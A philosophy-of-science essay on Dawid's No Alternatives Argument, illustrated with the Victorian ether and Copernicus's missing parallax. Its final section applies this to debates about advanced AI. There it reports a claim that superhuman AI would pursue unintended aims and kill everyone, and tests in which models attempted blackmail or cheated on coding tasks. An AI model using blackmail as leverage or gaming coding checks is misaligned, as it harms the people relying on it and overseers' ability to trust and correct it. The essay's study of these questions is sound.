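Of Dawid's kinds of non-empirical evidence, the failure to find rival theories bears most directly on the ether. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) suppose that scientists have searched hard for another theory that fits the known facts and have found none. This makes it more likely that few rivals exist, and if few exist, the theory scientists have is more likely to be right. The failure is not evidence in the ordinary sense, because string theory, for example, does not predict that scientists will fail to think of an alternative.

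They prove that the probability must rise under modest conditions. Having more possible rivals must never raise the chance of missing them all, or the chance that the existing theory holds up. Both chances must differ between at least two possible numbers of rivals. The scientist also must not be certain that the number of rivals is infinite.

How far it rises depends on how hard people looked, and invented numbers make this plain. Suppose there is an even chance that a theory has no rivals. If it has none, the chance that its predictions will hold up is 0.9, and if it has several, the chance is 0.3. The theory then starts at

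0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

Now suppose that scientists search so thoroughly that, if there were several rivals, they would miss them all only one time in five. They find none. The chance that there are no rivals rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83,

and the theory rises to 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.3 = 0.80. A lazier search gives much less.

| Chance of missing the rivals if they exist | Theory before the search | Theory after finding none |
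|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Dawid and colleagues recognize that scientists may also fail to find an alternative because the problem is too hard for them. If the scientists think it equally likely that they are in the first row or the last, their failure raises the theory's probability from 0.60 to 0.68 and the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.62. The second increase is proportionally larger, so the failure is stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that the theory is true.

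The argument has worked at least once. From the 1980s particle physicists were confident of the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass, largely because they had found nothing else that fitted the data, though they did not commit to any one version of it. In 2012 physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the particle it predicts.

Victorian physicists would have said the same about the ether, and Maxwell more or less did when he insisted that energy in transit must be in some medium. But they had hardly looked for alternatives. According to *A Sense of Crisis* (2012), the basic problem in the late nineteenth century was what the ether was like and how it interacted with matter, not whether it existed. Faraday proposed vibrating lines of force in 1846, but almost nobody tried to develop the idea. The ether therefore belongs near the bottom row of the table, where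 finding no alternative adds about one percentage point.

Dawid and colleagues could answer that this does not affect their argument, which requires a long and energetic search for alternatives. Under their rules, Faraday's suggestion would not count as a rival because it gave no predictions. Both replies are correct, and they show how easily people could misuse the argument. Someone who cannot conceive of an alternative has no reason to look for one, and may sincerely feel that the search is complete. A half-formed idea such as Faraday's also suggests that finished rivals may be within reach, but a count of finished theories leaves it out. In Dellsén's *Realism and the absence of rivals*, the likelihood that evidence leaves room for other theories depends on social and historical factors, including how scientists organize their communities. That fits British physics after 1860, where a student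 could build a career on vortices but not on Faraday's lines.

The argument also could not have supported the ether over empty space, however hard people had searched for rival theories. Dawid and colleagues count two theories as one if they make exactly the same predictions. By that rule, Lorentz's theory with an ether and Einstein's without one are the same theory, so no argument about rivals can favor one over the other.

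Tushar Menon objected that the argument gives strong support only if people start with implausible probabilities for the number of rival theories. In reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* defends the necessary starting probabilities as plausible in a successful field of research. But by 1870 optics was one of the most successful fields there had been, and its physicists accepted the ether. Practising scientists tend to be more careful. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that the cautious ones usually call a theory the best of the available alternatives, a description that fitted the ether theory for decades.

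Dawid's other two arguments would also have misled a Victorian. One is that a theory is more credible if it unexpectedly explains something outside its original purpose, as Maxwell's account of electricity had explained light. The other is that a theory is more credible if earlier theories in the same tradition, accepted for similar reasons, have succeeded, and wave optics had an excellent record. All three arguments supported Maxwell's theory. His equations deserved that trust, but his contemporaries trusted the equations and the ether together.

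Dawid's critics have not really answered one of his points. Replying to Ellis in the magazine Inference, he argued that such reasoning plays the same role when tests are available, because physicists must still judge how likely it is that there is a rival theory nobody has thought of. Michelson and Morley faced that problem in 1887, when they had a test of the ether but no alternative theory.

### Copernicus and the missing parallax

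Nicolaus Copernicus put the earth in motion round the sun in 1543, and astronomers waited 295 years for the observation that they had most wanted as proof, the yearly parallax of a star. Its size, in arcseconds, is

206,265 / d,

where d is the star's distance as a multiple of the sun's. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the sixteenth century, worked to an accuracy of about 60 arcseconds and saw no shift. The Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away, which meant more than 3,400 times as far as the sun. Bradley's failure in the 1720s pushed the limit to 400,000. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel finally measured the parallax of a faint star called 61 Cygni at about 0.31 arcseconds, which puts it some 660,000 times as far away as the sun.

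The historian van Dongen (2021), in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, uses Copernicus's theory to argue against Ellis and Silk. He says the theory was practically unfalsifiable until Galileo saw the phases of Venus through a telescope in 1610. Under Ellis and Silk's rule, he argues, several decades of work on it would not have been proper scholarship, which seems awkward.

The example is good for a slightly different reason. Ellis and Silk ask for possible evidence, and a Copernican in 1550 could have named some, including parallax itself. But when astronomers looked for parallax and did not find it, Copernicans said the stars were farther away. Newton likewise proposed a thinner ether, and supporters of supersymmetry now say the missing particles are heavier. None of these changes had any limit, so no failure could have been final. Ellis and Silk treat the change in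 supersymmetry as a mark of bad science, but the Copernicans made the same kind of change and were right.

Astronomers were justified in accepting the earth's motion before Bessel measured stellar parallax in 1838. The phases of Venus refuted Ptolemy's system, although they also agreed with Tycho's compromise, in which the sun circles the earth and carries the planets with it. Newton's mechanics then explained why the smaller body should go round the larger, and Bradley's discovery of aberration gave direct evidence of the earth's motion a century before Bessel. By 1838, several separate lines of evidence supported the earth's motion itself, not just the method of calculating where planets would appear. The ether never had such support, because its successes were evidence for the laws of light and not for the ether itself.

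### Whose examples?

The histories of Copernicus and the ether support different conclusions about string theory, so people can cite whichever fits the view they already hold. Kragh describes a project in the 1980s that tested philosophers' rules about how science develops against sixteen historical cases, from Copernicus to modern particle physics. The project established no interesting general method. One weakness, he says, was that the cases were chosen rather arbitrarily; other cases would have given a different result.

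Scientists who argue from history seldom choose their examples even that carefully. The English cosmologist Bernard Carr defended the multiverse by arguing that the known universe has always grown, so critics of the next enlargement are probably wrong again. Kragh points out, however, that Kepler's universe was much smaller than Copernicus's. Multiverse supporters cite Kepler's attempt to derive the sizes of the planets' orbits from geometry as a warning against expecting unique answers, and his ellipses as a model of open-mindedness.

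*MOND vs. dark matter in light of historical parallels* (2019) uses the ether to argue against dark matter, the unseen material that most astronomers infer from the way galaxies move. It calls the old arguments for the ether "no less compelling and cogent" than today's arguments for dark matter, and it argues for changing the laws of motion instead. In both cases people inferred a hidden substance from its supposed effects. But astronomers also inferred Neptune, which exists, and Vulcan, which does not, from their supposed effects, so the resemblance does not settle whether dark matter exists.

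Kragh's own cases favour testing. In the 1930s the British scientists Arthur Eddington and Arthur Milne tried to deduce the laws of nature almost entirely by reasoning. Eddington calculated constants such as the proton-to-electron mass ratio, and when measurements disagreed he blamed the measurements. Both theories failed. Kragh concludes that fundamental theories have needed some connection with experiment to succeed, but he adds that the pattern may not continue.

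The warning rules out using a handful of famous stories to estimate how often untested theories turn out true. It applies much less to counterexamples, because one case can refute a rule that allows no exceptions, however the case was chosen. The Copernican case refutes the rule that scientists should abandon a theory when the evidence it predicts fails to appear. The history of the ether is a counterexample to the rule that a long run of successes and no known rival are enough reason to believe every part of a theory.

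### Predictions about advanced AI

A similar dispute concerns artificial intelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if companies use anything like present training methods to build AI far more capable than people, it will pursue aims that nobody intended and kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". A reader commenting on a copy of the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rest on logic, since the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems.

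Part of the prediction is about what current training produces, and experiments have already provided some evidence about that. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that attempted blackmail in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and resembles human misconduct more than the pursuit of alien aims, and that developers have made successive models easier to control. More experiments could help settle this if each side said beforehand what it expected.

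The rest is about systems able to overpower humanity, which nobody has built. Yudkowsky and Soares say that safety methods would have to work on such a system the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect intermediate stages in which people can find and correct faults. Experiments on weaker systems are relevant here only if their results carry over to stronger ones, which the two sides dispute. Fresnel's stationary ether passed every test until instruments became sensitive enough to refute it. That is a reason not to assume that results will carry over, but it does not make catastrophe likely.
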